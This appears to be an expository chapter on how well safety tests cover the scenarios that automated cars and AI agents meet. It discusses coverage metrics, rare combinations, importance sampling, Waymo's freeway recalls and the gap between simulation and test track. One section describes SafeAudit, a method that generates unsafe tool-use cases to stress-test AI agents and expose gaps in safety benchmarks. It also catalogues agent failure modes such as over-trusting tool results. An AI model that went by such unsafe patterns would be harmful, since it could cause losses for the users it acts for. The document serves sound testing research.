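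In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) estimated how much data a complete set of categories needs. They trained a neural network to sort three-second highway scenes into categories, then added an imaginary category that made up 0.1% of scenes. Finally, they simulated drawing scenes at random until every category had appeared at least once. The table shows how many scenes were enough in 95% of simulations.

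| Categories in use | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The training set had 9,841 scenes. By this test, it is complete if the network sorts the scenes into 64 categories but far from complete if the network sorts the same scenes into 128. One very rare category could explain most of the difference, because a category with only one scene would take about 29,500 draws to appear with 95% confidence.

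Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the number of categories. They also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common, so "0.1% of scenes" doesn't mean 0.1% of real traffic.

Pooling databases helps with rare categories, but more recordings don't add a category that nobody has defined. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European project that lets testers search several scenario databases through one interface.

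### Parameter ranges

To measure parameter coverage, a tester divides the range of each parameter into intervals and calculates the share of the resulting cells that contain at least one test. Unlike t-way coverage, this measure uses combinations of all the parameters at once, so the number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters. Three parameters with six intervals each form 216 cells, and ten form about 60 million.

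Hawkins and Alexander tested a simulated car that had to find a target on a road map. They grouped the possible maps into 216 cells by three distances: from the start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. One test generator ran only maps that filled an empty cell, and it filled about 80% of the cells. A random generator with the same computing time ran 218 maps but filled only 36%. If each map had been equally likely to fall in any cell, the 218 maps would have filled about 64%, so the random generator kept producing similar maps.

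Despite this large difference in coverage, the two generators were about equally good at finding seven faults that the researchers had planted in the car's software, with only a very slight advantage for the coverage-guided generator. This is evidence against a close link between coverage and fault detection, but the researchers had picked seven relatively easy-to-trigger faults from a set of 20, which left little room for a better generator to show an advantage.

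A cell can also be too wide, like the one-second ranges for the pedestrian's timing in the previous section. If one cell contains every cut-in with a closing speed of 5 to 10 m/s and a gap of 10 to 20 meters, the time to collision ranges from 1 to 4 seconds. A test at 7.5 m/s and 15 meters gives the car 2 seconds and marks the cell as covered, but doesn't show whether the car can cope with the hardest cut-ins in that cell. Parameters that nobody listed, such as worn lane markings, don't have cells.

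### The system's own responses

Response coverage is the share of listed behaviors that the system has shown during testing. If a tester lists four responses for a car (holding its speed, braking gently, braking hard and changing lanes) and four kinds of scene, there are 16 pairs of scene and response, and a suite that produces 12 of them has 75% coverage. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a measure based on such pairs to test Baidu's Apollo software. It describes the range of actions a car can take as limitless, so any finite list has to group them.

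A low score is hard to interpret because the four missing pairs could be tests that nobody wrote or things the car should never do, such as braking hard on an empty road. Fixing the car's habit of swerving may even lower its response coverage. The measure also misses responses that the system lacks. If a car never makes way for ambulances, a tester who lists its responses by watching it drive won't list "makes way".

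Some testers measure the share of a neural network's neurons that a test suite activates. Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, cite several studies that found no significant correlation between such measures and a suite's ability to detect faults.

*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measures variety in both parameters and responses. Its program counts the parameter cells it has reached and compares the system's path in each test with its paths in earlier tests. While the program is finding failures, it makes small changes to scenarios that are already sensitive to change. When failures become scarce, it moves to cells it hasn't tried.

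Chu and colleagues ran DiCriTest on five systems: a collision avoidance system for small aircraft, a group of agents navigating a shared space, a walking robot and two driving agents. On average, it produced 56% more failures than MDPFuzz, an earlier search tool. An increase of 183% on one of the driving agents raised that average, and the median increase was 25%.

On the aircraft system, DiCriTest found 2.7 times as many failures as random testing but covered fewer than half as many cells (135 versus 303). The paper's formula counts every cell that contains a test, but its results table labels these figures as the diversity of the failing scenarios. If the label is right, random testing found failures in more than twice as many cells, and a developer who wants to know all the ways a system can fail might prefer random testing.

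Varied parameters don't guarantee varied responses either. On one driving agent, DiCriTest covered 42 cells and MDPFuzz covered 9, but the paths in DiCriTest's failures were much more alike than those in MDPFuzz's, by the study's own measure. Chu and colleagues attribute this to different parameter values triggering similar failures.

### Known failure types

A tester can also list the ways in which systems are known to fail and count the share that the suite includes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, sort the failures of AI agents by mechanism and position. There are five mechanisms:

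- ambiguity, where the agent picks one of several valid candidates without checking
- staleness, where a value changes after the agent reads it
- a gap, where the agent goes ahead without necessary information or a necessary step
- substitution, where the agent finds the right source but uses the wrong part of it
- over-trust, where the agent accepts an unverified claim or tool result

Each of the five mechanisms can occur when the agent retrieves information, fits it into a tool call, chooses an action or checks the result. Crossing the mechanisms with these four positions gives 20 cells, so a suite with failures in 13 of them has 65% coverage.

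The payment example would involve at least three cells. Choosing between two contacts is ambiguity in choosing an action, accepting the old account number is over-trust in retrieval, and skipping the final check is a gap in checking. Three separate tests would fill those cells, so the suite could reach 100% coverage without putting all three problems in one conversation. Covering every combination of three cells would require testing 1,140 combinations.

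### How SafeAudit examines a benchmark

Chen and colleagues also built SafeAudit, which tests how much of the danger in an environment an existing benchmark has missed. They turn the benchmark into safety rules, give those rules to an agent and see what still goes wrong. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads descriptions of an environment's tools, such as those for email or travel booking, and writes 25 patterns of unsafe interaction. Each pattern names a chain of tool calls and the point at which it fails.
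2. The model turns each pattern into 20 test cases, varying the user's job, situation and style of delegating. Some of these users have waived the right to confirm a choice.
3. A language model converts each case in the existing benchmark into a rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". An algorithm selects a small set of rules that together make the agent safe on the benchmark, and a person removes duplicates. This left between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
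4. The agent attempts the 500 new cases with the rules in its instructions. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 that a judge model still finds unsafe after the rules have run out.

In one case, the agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from a different, forwarded thread.

Chen and colleagues examined four environments from each of three benchmarks, using three models as agents. The table shows SafeAudit's uncovered rates for each benchmark, averaged over its four environments.

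| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The individual rates range from 5.6% to 78.0%. Chen and colleagues summarize them by saying that the benchmarks fail to expose more than 20% of unsafe behavior. The average across all 36 combinations of environment and model is 31%, but 17 of the 36 rates are below 20%.

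SafeAudit and two other generators each wrote 500 cases per environment. DirectGen asks a language model for ways the agent could fail, and SIRAJ starts from a fixed list of risk categories. SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of the 36 combinations, and SIRAJ did in the other five.

Stronger models had lower uncovered rates. Across five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5's rates were between 6.6% and 13.4%, while those of Qwen3-32B, the worst of the five newer models, were between 27.8% and 46.4%. In the four environments where the researchers tested both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, the average was 60% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for GPT-5. The benchmark was equally complete for both models, so the uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark.

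A low rate can also come from a weak agent. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rates of the original three models on Agent-SafetyBench, but it completed only 56% to 72% of simple, harmless tasks there, compared with 84% to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. It may have avoided some unsafe actions because it couldn't carry them out, as with the phone agents that seemed safe because they rarely did anything relevant.

### What the uncovered rate measures

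A rate of 78% means that a benchmark misses 78% of the cases SafeAudit generated, not 78% of the dangers the benchmark's users face. SafeAudit instructs the language model to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block. DirectGen doesn't, so some of SafeAudit's lead over it may come from asking for harder cases instead of from working through chains of tool calls.

A language model also generates the cases instead of drawing them from logs, so their mix doesn't show how often each kind occurs in real use. Suppose 95% of real requests are routine and 2% of those stay unsafe under the rules, while the other 5% are ambiguous and 60% of those stay unsafe. The uncovered rate would be 4.9% in real use, but 31% in a generated set with equal numbers of both. Testers could get closer to the real rate by giving the same rules to an agent and running it on scenarios recombined from logs, in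 the proportions found there.

The rate also depends on how Chen and colleagues apply the rules. Their published algorithm gives the agent one rule at a time and removes a case as soon as the judge calls it safe. This could make the rate too high, because some cases might need two rules together, or too low, because each rule gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. With a set of 12 rules, an agent that acts unsafely in 90% of attempts at a case, whichever rule it is given, has only a 28% chance of acting unsafely in all 12 attempts. Cases that were safe without any rule also count as covered.

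When the researchers shuffled the order of the rules, the final rate had a standard deviation of 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the environment. The order can't affect the final rate if the algorithm works as published and every run gives the same result. Either the results vary a good deal from run to run, or the agent kept earlier rules as it received new ones.

The judge is another source of error. It is a small language model that gets 8.5% of cases wrong. GPT-5's lowest uncovered rate was 6.6%, so the judge's mistakes could account for all of it if the judge misclassifies the same cases every time. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge. SafeAudit still led in all four environments, but its lead in the email environment fell from 25 points to 12.

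Some cases may also be invalid in the sense used earlier. The researchers gave the generator examples and tool descriptions, and discarded cases with formatting errors. They don't describe checking that each case has a safe outcome the judge would accept, for example with the scripted runs that would expose a contradictory task.

In two environments, Chen and colleagues calculated the uncovered rate for the first 10 cases, the first 20 and so on up to 100. The rate rose and then leveled off, which they interpret as the generator gradually approaching broader coverage. But the rate is the share of cases that stay unsafe, so a plateau shows only that this share has stabilized. If 5 of the first 10 cases stay unsafe and so do 50 of the first 100, the rate is 50% both times, even though the generator has found ten times as many unsafe cases. To show that the generator is running out of new dangers,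 the researchers would need to plot the number of distinct failure types.

To measure novelty, a language model sorted the cases that stayed unsafe and matched them against the benchmark. In most environments, more than half had a mechanism, position or kind of situation that the benchmark lacked. This supports the more modest conclusion that a system can pass one of these benchmarks without being tested for some recognizable kinds of failure, even if nobody knows how often those failures occur.

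### Why suites with equal coverage find different failures

Two suites can have the same coverage percentage but fill different cells. If each fills 170 of 216 cells, the 46 that one leaves empty may include the only cell in which the car fails. Two suites can also fill the same cells with different tests. In the cut-in cell described earlier, one suite might use an 11-meter gap closing at 10 m/s, which leaves 1.1 seconds to collision, and the other a 20-meter gap closing at 5 m/s, which leaves 4 seconds. A car that brakes half a second late could fail the first test and pass the second.

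A coverage measure tracks fault detection only if suites with higher coverage find more distinct faults than suites of the same size with lower coverage. The comparison holds size fixed because adding tests usually increases both coverage and the number of faults found. It counts distinct faults because many tests in a suite can find the same one.

Neelofar and Aleti compared several measures with the number of bugs that test suites found in simulated driving. Four existing measures of variety, including the average distance between scenarios, had zero, weak or inconsistent correlations with the number of bugs. The researchers' own measures correlated strongly with it. To calculate them, they pick the scenario features that best predict whether a test fails, place every test on a two-dimensional map based on those features, and measure the area the suite occupies.

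This result is more encouraging than the others, but we should expect some correlation with failures because the method uses test failures to choose the features. A harder trial would be to choose the features using one driving system's failures and then check whether the area predicts how many faults a suite finds in another system.

Driving companies don't seem to have solved the problem of deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*, and none reported an established method for doing so. Some said they rely partly on engineering experience.

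A developer with records of real failures can test directly whether suites with higher coverage reproduce more of them. Someone sets aside 20 of those failures before the testers write their list of categories, parameters or failure types. The testers then build many suites of equal size but different coverage, and count how many of the 20 failures each suite reproduces. If suites with 90% coverage reproduce no more than suites with 60%, covering the rest of the list is unlikely to help, and the testers need a different one.

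## Rare combinations and behaviors missing from the log

The sixth premise is that the log contains the pieces that matter. A situation can be absent from a log for three reasons:

- It is an unrecorded combination. The log has all of its pieces, but they never occurred together while anyone was recording, like the braking car, the cut-in and the pedestrian on the city street.
- It is an impossible combination, such as a refund without a purchase, and no amount of recording would capture it.
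- It contains a missing primitive, a kind of behavior that the log doesn't hold at all, such as a driver reversing up a freeway ramp.

Recombination can fill only the first of these gaps.

Unrecorded combinations are also hard to tell apart from impossible ones, because both appear as zeros in a table of counts. Adding 1 to every count, as the aircraft encounter model does, raises the count of an impossible combination as much as that of a rare one. Testers rely on constraints and plausibility filters to separate impossible combinations from those that are merely unrecorded. A primitive missing from the log has no row in the table at all.

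### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of encounters, and a tester runs it on n encounters drawn at random from real use. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A car that passes 3,000 encounters could therefore still fail in as many as one in 1,000. If its true failure rate were higher, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000.

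The same arithmetic applies to what a log contains. A behavior that occurs once in ten million conversations has this chance of appearing at least once in a million of them:

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Ten million conversations would raise the chance to 63%, and it takes about 30 million to reach 95%.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). If some type of crash had never happened in those miles, the upper bound on its rate would be about one per 90 million miles. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the older miles may describe a different technology. If only the latest 10 million miles came from the current version, the bound would be one per 3.3 million miles.

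The bigger problem is that recombined tests aren't independent. The 60,000 combinations from the earlier example log all reuse the same 30 pedestrians. If some pedestrians move in a way that the car can't handle, the tester has 30 independent chances to include one, not 60,000. If the car passes every test, the formula seems to put its failure rate below one in 20,000, but the upper bound on the share of such pedestrians is 9.5%. Recombination produces a lot of evidence about how the car handles combinations, but none about pedestrians unlike those 30.

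### Estimating how much is missing

A tester can estimate how often the system will meet something new, even without knowing what it will be. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ n₁ / N

If a log has N encounters and n₁ kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is a new kind is about n₁/N. With 1,000 encounters and 12 kinds that appear once each, that chance is about 1.2%.

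This works because the next real encounter is in much the same position as one removed from the log. When an encounter is removed, the rest of the log lacks its kind exactly when that kind appeared only once. This is true of 12 of the 1,000 encounters, so the chance that the next encounter is of a kind missing from the log is about 12 in 1,000.

The estimate can also show what share of new combinations could be built from primitives already in the log. Suppose a log has 10,000 encounters, and 1,500 of them have a combination of primitives that appears only once in the log. The next encounter then has about a 15% chance of containing a new combination. If only 5 encounters contain a primitive found in no other, the chance of a new primitive is about 0.05%. Almost all new combinations would then consist of primitives already in the log, which is the most favorable case for recombination. If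 the chance of a new primitive were 5% instead, a third of the new combinations would contain a primitive that the tester doesn't have. Impossible combinations don't distort either estimate, because they never occur.

With only five such encounters, the true chance of a new primitive could easily be half or double the estimate. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides behavior. If the tester sorts the same 10,000 encounters into 15 broad kinds, each with hundreds of instances, n₁ is zero and nothing seems to be missing. If the kinds are very fine, nearly every encounter is unique.

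The estimate measures how often a car will encounter something missing from the log, but not how dangerous the encounter will be. An unseen 0.05% could be harmless variations in lane position, or it could include every way the car might kill someone. The estimate also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same source as the log. De Gelder and colleagues' motorway recordings can give a good estimate of how often a motorway driver will meet something new, but not of what happens when the car leaves the motorway.

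### Conditions that tend to occur together

When a log doesn't contain a combination, a tester may estimate its frequency by multiplying the frequencies of its parts. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a flooded lane, and one in 1,000 involves a traffic light that has lost power. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 1,000,000 encounters. But storms cause both. If a tenth of the flooded lanes are near a dead traffic light, the frequency is

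1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

In ten million encounters, a fleet would face this combination 1,000 times instead of 10.

A small log is not enough to tell which figure is right. If the combination occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a log of 10,000 encounters still has a 37% chance of missing it. When the log contains no instances, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of three in 10,000, which is 300 times the estimate from multiplying.

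Looking for floods first is more efficient. If a tester collects 50 recordings of flooded lanes, perhaps by sending cars out after storms, and finds a dead traffic light nearby in 5 of them, the estimated share is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. That is enough to rule out independence, which predicts 0.1%. But the recordings have to include typical floods, because a crew that drives only through the worst storms will overestimate the overlap.

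Some statistical traffic models make the same mistake about road users. Lu and colleagues point out that these models typically treat each user as independent of the others, which leaves out the subtle interactions between them. Assuming independence can also make a combination look more common than it is. Drivers slow down on ice, so multiplying the frequency of ice by the frequency of speeding overestimates how often people drive fast on ice.

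In the payment example, having duplicate contacts probably makes a user more likely to waive confirmation. When two names match, the agent asks which contractor the user means, and a user who gets many such questions is more likely to tell the agent to stop asking. Waivers will therefore be most common among users with many duplicate contacts, for whom they are most dangerous. A tester who assigns waivers to users at random will underestimate how often the agent faces an ambiguous name and a waiver together.

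### Testing dangerous events more often than they occur

A tester who draws encounters at their real frequencies spends nearly all the computing time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling avoids this by running dangerous encounters more often and correcting for it afterwards with weights, much as Pomalapally and colleagues reweighted their stored runs:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

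Here fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the weight, where p(xᵢ) is the probability of the run's scenario in real use and q(xᵢ) is the probability the tester assigned to that scenario.

Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is a dangerous cut-in, and that a tester makes dangerous cut-ins half of a suite of 2,000 runs. Each dangerous run has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and each ordinary run has a weight of about 2. If the car crashes in 50 of the 1,000 dangerous runs and in none of the ordinary ones, the estimated crash rate is

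(50 × 0.0002) / 2,000 = 0.000005

This is one crash per 200,000 encounters. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about ten million encounters to see 50 crashes, so the method reduces the number of encounters needed by a factor of 5,000. A covering array can't produce an estimate like this by itself because it doesn't account for how often each combination occurs.

The saving depends on knowing which encounters cause crashes. Suppose the car also crashes in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody expected. The true crash rate is then three times the estimate. The 1,000 ordinary runs have a 1% chance of including such a crash. If one occurs, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 67 times the true rate. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors cancel out if the experiment is repeated many times. But a developer who runs it once will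 most likely get an estimate that is too low, with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Feng and Liu's adversarial traffic

The best-known use of importance sampling in driving tests comes from Shuo Feng and Henry Liu's group. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues simulate a highway on which the other cars usually behave as human drivers do in recorded data. At selected moments, one of those cars is more likely than a human driver to make a dangerous maneuver.

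The program chooses when to stage a maneuver, and which one, by multiplying how often human drivers make it in that situation by how likely it is to cause a crash. It estimates the likelihood of a crash with simpler stand-in models of the car under test. A maneuver scores highly only if it is both dangerous and reasonably common, so the program is unlikely to stage one that human drivers almost never make.

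The changes have to be sparse because the weights multiply. If a human would cut in at that moment with probability 0.001 and the program makes it cut in with probability 0.5, the run's weight is 0.002. A second such maneuver reduces it to 0.000004. If every car's behavior changed at every moment, the weights would vary so much that a few runs would determine the whole estimate. Feng and colleagues report that their sparse changes reduced the driving needed by several orders of magnitude compared with ordinary simulation.

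*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to control when the other cars drive dangerously. Reinforcement learning, which improves a network's choices through trial and reward, works poorly here because very few moments of driving affect whether a crash happens. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and connected the critical ones.

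They then tested a real automated car on a highway test track and an urban one, feeding simulated traffic into its software so that collisions caused no damage. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. At those rates, 300 million miles of testing would shrink to between 3,000 and 300,000 miles.

This is strong evidence that the method saves time, but it doesn't show that the crash rate is right. The weights convert the results back to the rate in the group's model of normal traffic. If human drivers on a real highway cut in ten times as often as the model predicts, the estimate will be far too low, and running more tests will make it more precise without correcting the error.

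Later work by members of the group addresses both parts of this problem. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan, Zou and colleagues say that getting the frequency of dangerous events right has long been difficult in simulation. They built a traffic model that reproduced recorded rates of crashes and near-misses in urban driving. The weights need the same kind of check against recorded rates. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), Yang, Sun and colleagues warn that testing can become much less efficient when the car under test differs greatly from what testers assumed. The published speed-ups therefore may not carry over to a car with unusual weaknesses.

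Lu and colleagues, including Feng, note that as automated cars become safer, they get into fewer dangerous situations, so their logs contain less of the data needed to model such situations. The researchers propose drawing on records of human crashes, which continue to accumulate. These records would help, but they overrepresent human mistakes, such as falling asleep, and contain nothing about how people behave around driverless cars.

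The objection about frequencies is especially serious for recombined scenarios. A tester recombines a log to get combinations it doesn't contain, so the tester has no count from which to calculate p. Suppose the car crashes in 5% of tests that combine a flooded lane with a dead traffic light. If the two conditions are independent, the combination contributes one crash per 20 million encounters. If its frequency is at the upper bound from a log of 10,000 encounters, it contributes one per 67,000. When the range is this wide, further simulation is almost useless, and the tester should instead spend money on finding out how often the two conditions coincide.

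### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Sataua reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

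The DMV had restricted Waymo's freeway driving after similar incidents in May. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers 13 incidents. On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction.

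The individual elements were ordinary. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) describes construction zones as a daily feature of US freeways, and cones and closure signs come with them. It is less clear whether the failures needed an unusual combination. Waymo says the cars in the May incidents put avoiding other freeway hazards first "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The failure needed both a hazard and a closure if a car crossed the cones to avoid something else, but the closure alone may have been enough if the car didn't recognize the zone. The recall report doesn't identify the other hazards or specify which explanation applies to each of the seven cars. The Phoenix incidents look more like single-factor failures, since those cars didn't recognize the closures.

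The dates suggest that the circumstances weren't extremely rare, but they also show why the incidents shouldn't be counted as independent trials. All 13 happened on three days, with one, five and seven incidents. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so a tester estimating how often a dangerous closure arises should count each closure once, however many cars make the mistake there.

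Waymo then changed the software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards and slow down when the car might be inside one. Every car capable of driverless operation had the update by June 29, according to the amended recall report Waymo sent to NHTSA in July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Waymo issued another recall for all 4,488 of its driverless cars, and at the end of November its only remedy was still to keep them off freeways.

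By autumn, Waymo's records contained freeway closures, including 13 that its cars had handled badly. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays the company's description of "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. That description could still be accurate, because closures are common but a particular layout of cones, signs and nearby traffic may be rare. Checking this would require knowing how many closures the cars passed without trouble. Eight failures in 800 closures would mean that the software was bad at closures in general, while eight in 800,000 would point to a much more specific problem.

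Neither version of the spring recall report describes the scenarios Waymo had tested, so the incidents don't show that the company overlooked the combination. It could have tested closures thoroughly in simulation and still missed the failure, for example because the simulated cones were easier to recognize than real ones.

Another recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, is a clearer case of two factors combining. On roads with higher speed limits, Waymo cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. On April 20, an empty car met an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Flooded lanes and 40 mph roads are both easy to find in a driving log, so a tester could build a relevant test by moving a recorded flood to a faster road.

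### When the piece itself is missing

The traffic break poses a different problem because the log may lack a behavior the test needs. Rivers reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake the police, who then blocked its way. A tester whose log had no traffic breaks might try to build one from a slow car ahead and a free lane beside it. But those pieces would make an ordinary overtaking test, in which passing the slow car is correct. Passing is dangerous in a traffic break because the police are deliberately holding traffic back, and no recording of an ordinary slow driver includes that behavior.

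Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about finding a complete set of primitives. In *VistaScenario*, they write that all complex vehicle interactions can be represented as combinations of five basic types: following another vehicle, meeting one head-on, taking another's right of way (usually by changing lanes), merging where the road requires it, and crossing paths at a place such as an intersection.

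That may be true at their level of description. But their scheme classifies a car behind a traffic break as following another vehicle, just as it would in a traffic jam. The five types are useful for sorting recordings, as the researchers intended, but a tester can't use them to confirm that nothing is missing, because a completely new behavior would still fall under one of the five. The types also cover only vehicles, so they leave out a police officer directing traffic by hand. That gap matters in practice, since Waymo's other recall in November concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

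A software update can suddenly introduce primitives missing from the log by giving an AI agent an ability that no earlier version had. Suppose the payment agent used to forget everything at the end of each conversation, and its developer now gives it a permanent memory. In March, a user tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation while paying a series of small bills. In June, the same user asks it to pay a contractor. The agent remembers the waiver and sends $8,000 without asking for confirmation. The old log contains thousands of waivers, but they all expired when their conversations ended.

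A tester who thinks of this danger can build part of the test from the log by placing a recorded waiver before a payment request from a later conversation, to see whether the agent applies old permissions too broadly. But the users in the log knew that the agent remembered nothing, so they spelled out the name, the amount and the account each time. Once users learn that it remembers, some will write "pay him the usual", and the agent will have to work out who "he" is and which payment was usual. Rearranging the old messages can't produce that request.

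A Good–Turing estimate from the old log would give no warning either. It might put the chance of an unseen kind of request at 0.05%, but that figure applies to users of an agent without memory.

The developer can write the first tests by hand, let employees use the new version, and then release it to a small group of users. If "pay him the usual" and similar requests make up one in 500 conversations, about 1,500 conversations give a 95% chance of recording at least one. The developer should keep collecting conversations after that, because people need time to discover what an agent can do, and their requests in the first week may be quite different from those after six months.

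## Whether test results predict failures in real use

Developers run safety tests to find failures they can fix and to learn how often the system will fail once people use it. The seventh premise, that test results predict results in use, matters more for the second goal.

To find failures, a tester should fill the suite with difficult scenarios, since easy ones rarely reveal anything. The failure rate in use also depends on how often each situation arises:

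failure rate = Σ (exposure to a situation) × (chance of failing in it)

A suite of difficult scenarios measures only how likely a system is to fail in difficult situations, so it can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous. Version A of a driving system fails in 20% of dangerous encounters and 0.001% of ordinary ones, while version B fails in 10% and 0.05%. B fails half as often as A on a suite of dangerous encounters, but on the road A fails about 21 times in 100,000 encounters and B about 60 times. Importance sampling can correct the estimate, but only if the tester knows how often each kind of encounter occurs in real use.

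AI developers see gaps between test results and failures in real use. OpenAI has a set of hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the hard prompts on harassment. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate for harassment was 63 per 100,000 replies, more than 300 times lower. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

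### From simulation to the test track

A driving simulator can produce failures that wouldn't happen on a road (false alarms) or miss ones that would (missed failures). *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) checked for both with a real car at a test facility in California. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's Apollo software, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road and then walked on.

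The researchers wrote the scenario in Scenic with three parameters: when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. They simulated 1,294 versions in a detailed digital copy of the site. They counted a run as unsafe if the centers of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other, which happened in 2% of runs. They then chose seven versions to test on the track, where a motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been comfortably safe.

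| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

The track results are good evidence that simulation can find real failures. Only 2% of the simulated versions were unsafe, and when two of the unsafe ones were tested on the track, five runs were unsafe, including one collision with the dummy. Testing all 1,294 versions on the track would have been impractical, because setup took eight people half a day and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

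The same results are very weak evidence of how often the car would fail at this junction. About 98% of the simulated versions were safe, so the real failure rate depends mainly on how often those versions turn out to be unsafe on the track. The comfortably safe versions had no unsafe runs in five, but by the zero-failure formula their true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 45%.

Fremont and colleagues suggest several causes for the disagreements. GPS errors changed the car's starting position, and someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The simulated laser sensor returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator. Repeated track runs of the same version also differed a lot, with the closest distance in one version ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 meters.

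To separate these causes, the team measured what the dummy did in four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated paths were still about 0.9 to 1.4 meters from the real path on average, by a measure that tolerates differences in timing. The five simulations differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4 meters. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly account for a slight uphill slope.

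The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened after Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, isolated the causes more directly by replacing one part of the simulation at a time. They used a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. Besides fully simulated and fully real runs, they drove the real car with simulated sensor data, and with real sensor data to which they had added virtual obstacles. They tested an end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns camera images into steering, and a modular system, which detects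 obstacles with a laser sensor and then plans a path. The table shows how many runs failed.

| System and track | Fully real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
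| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

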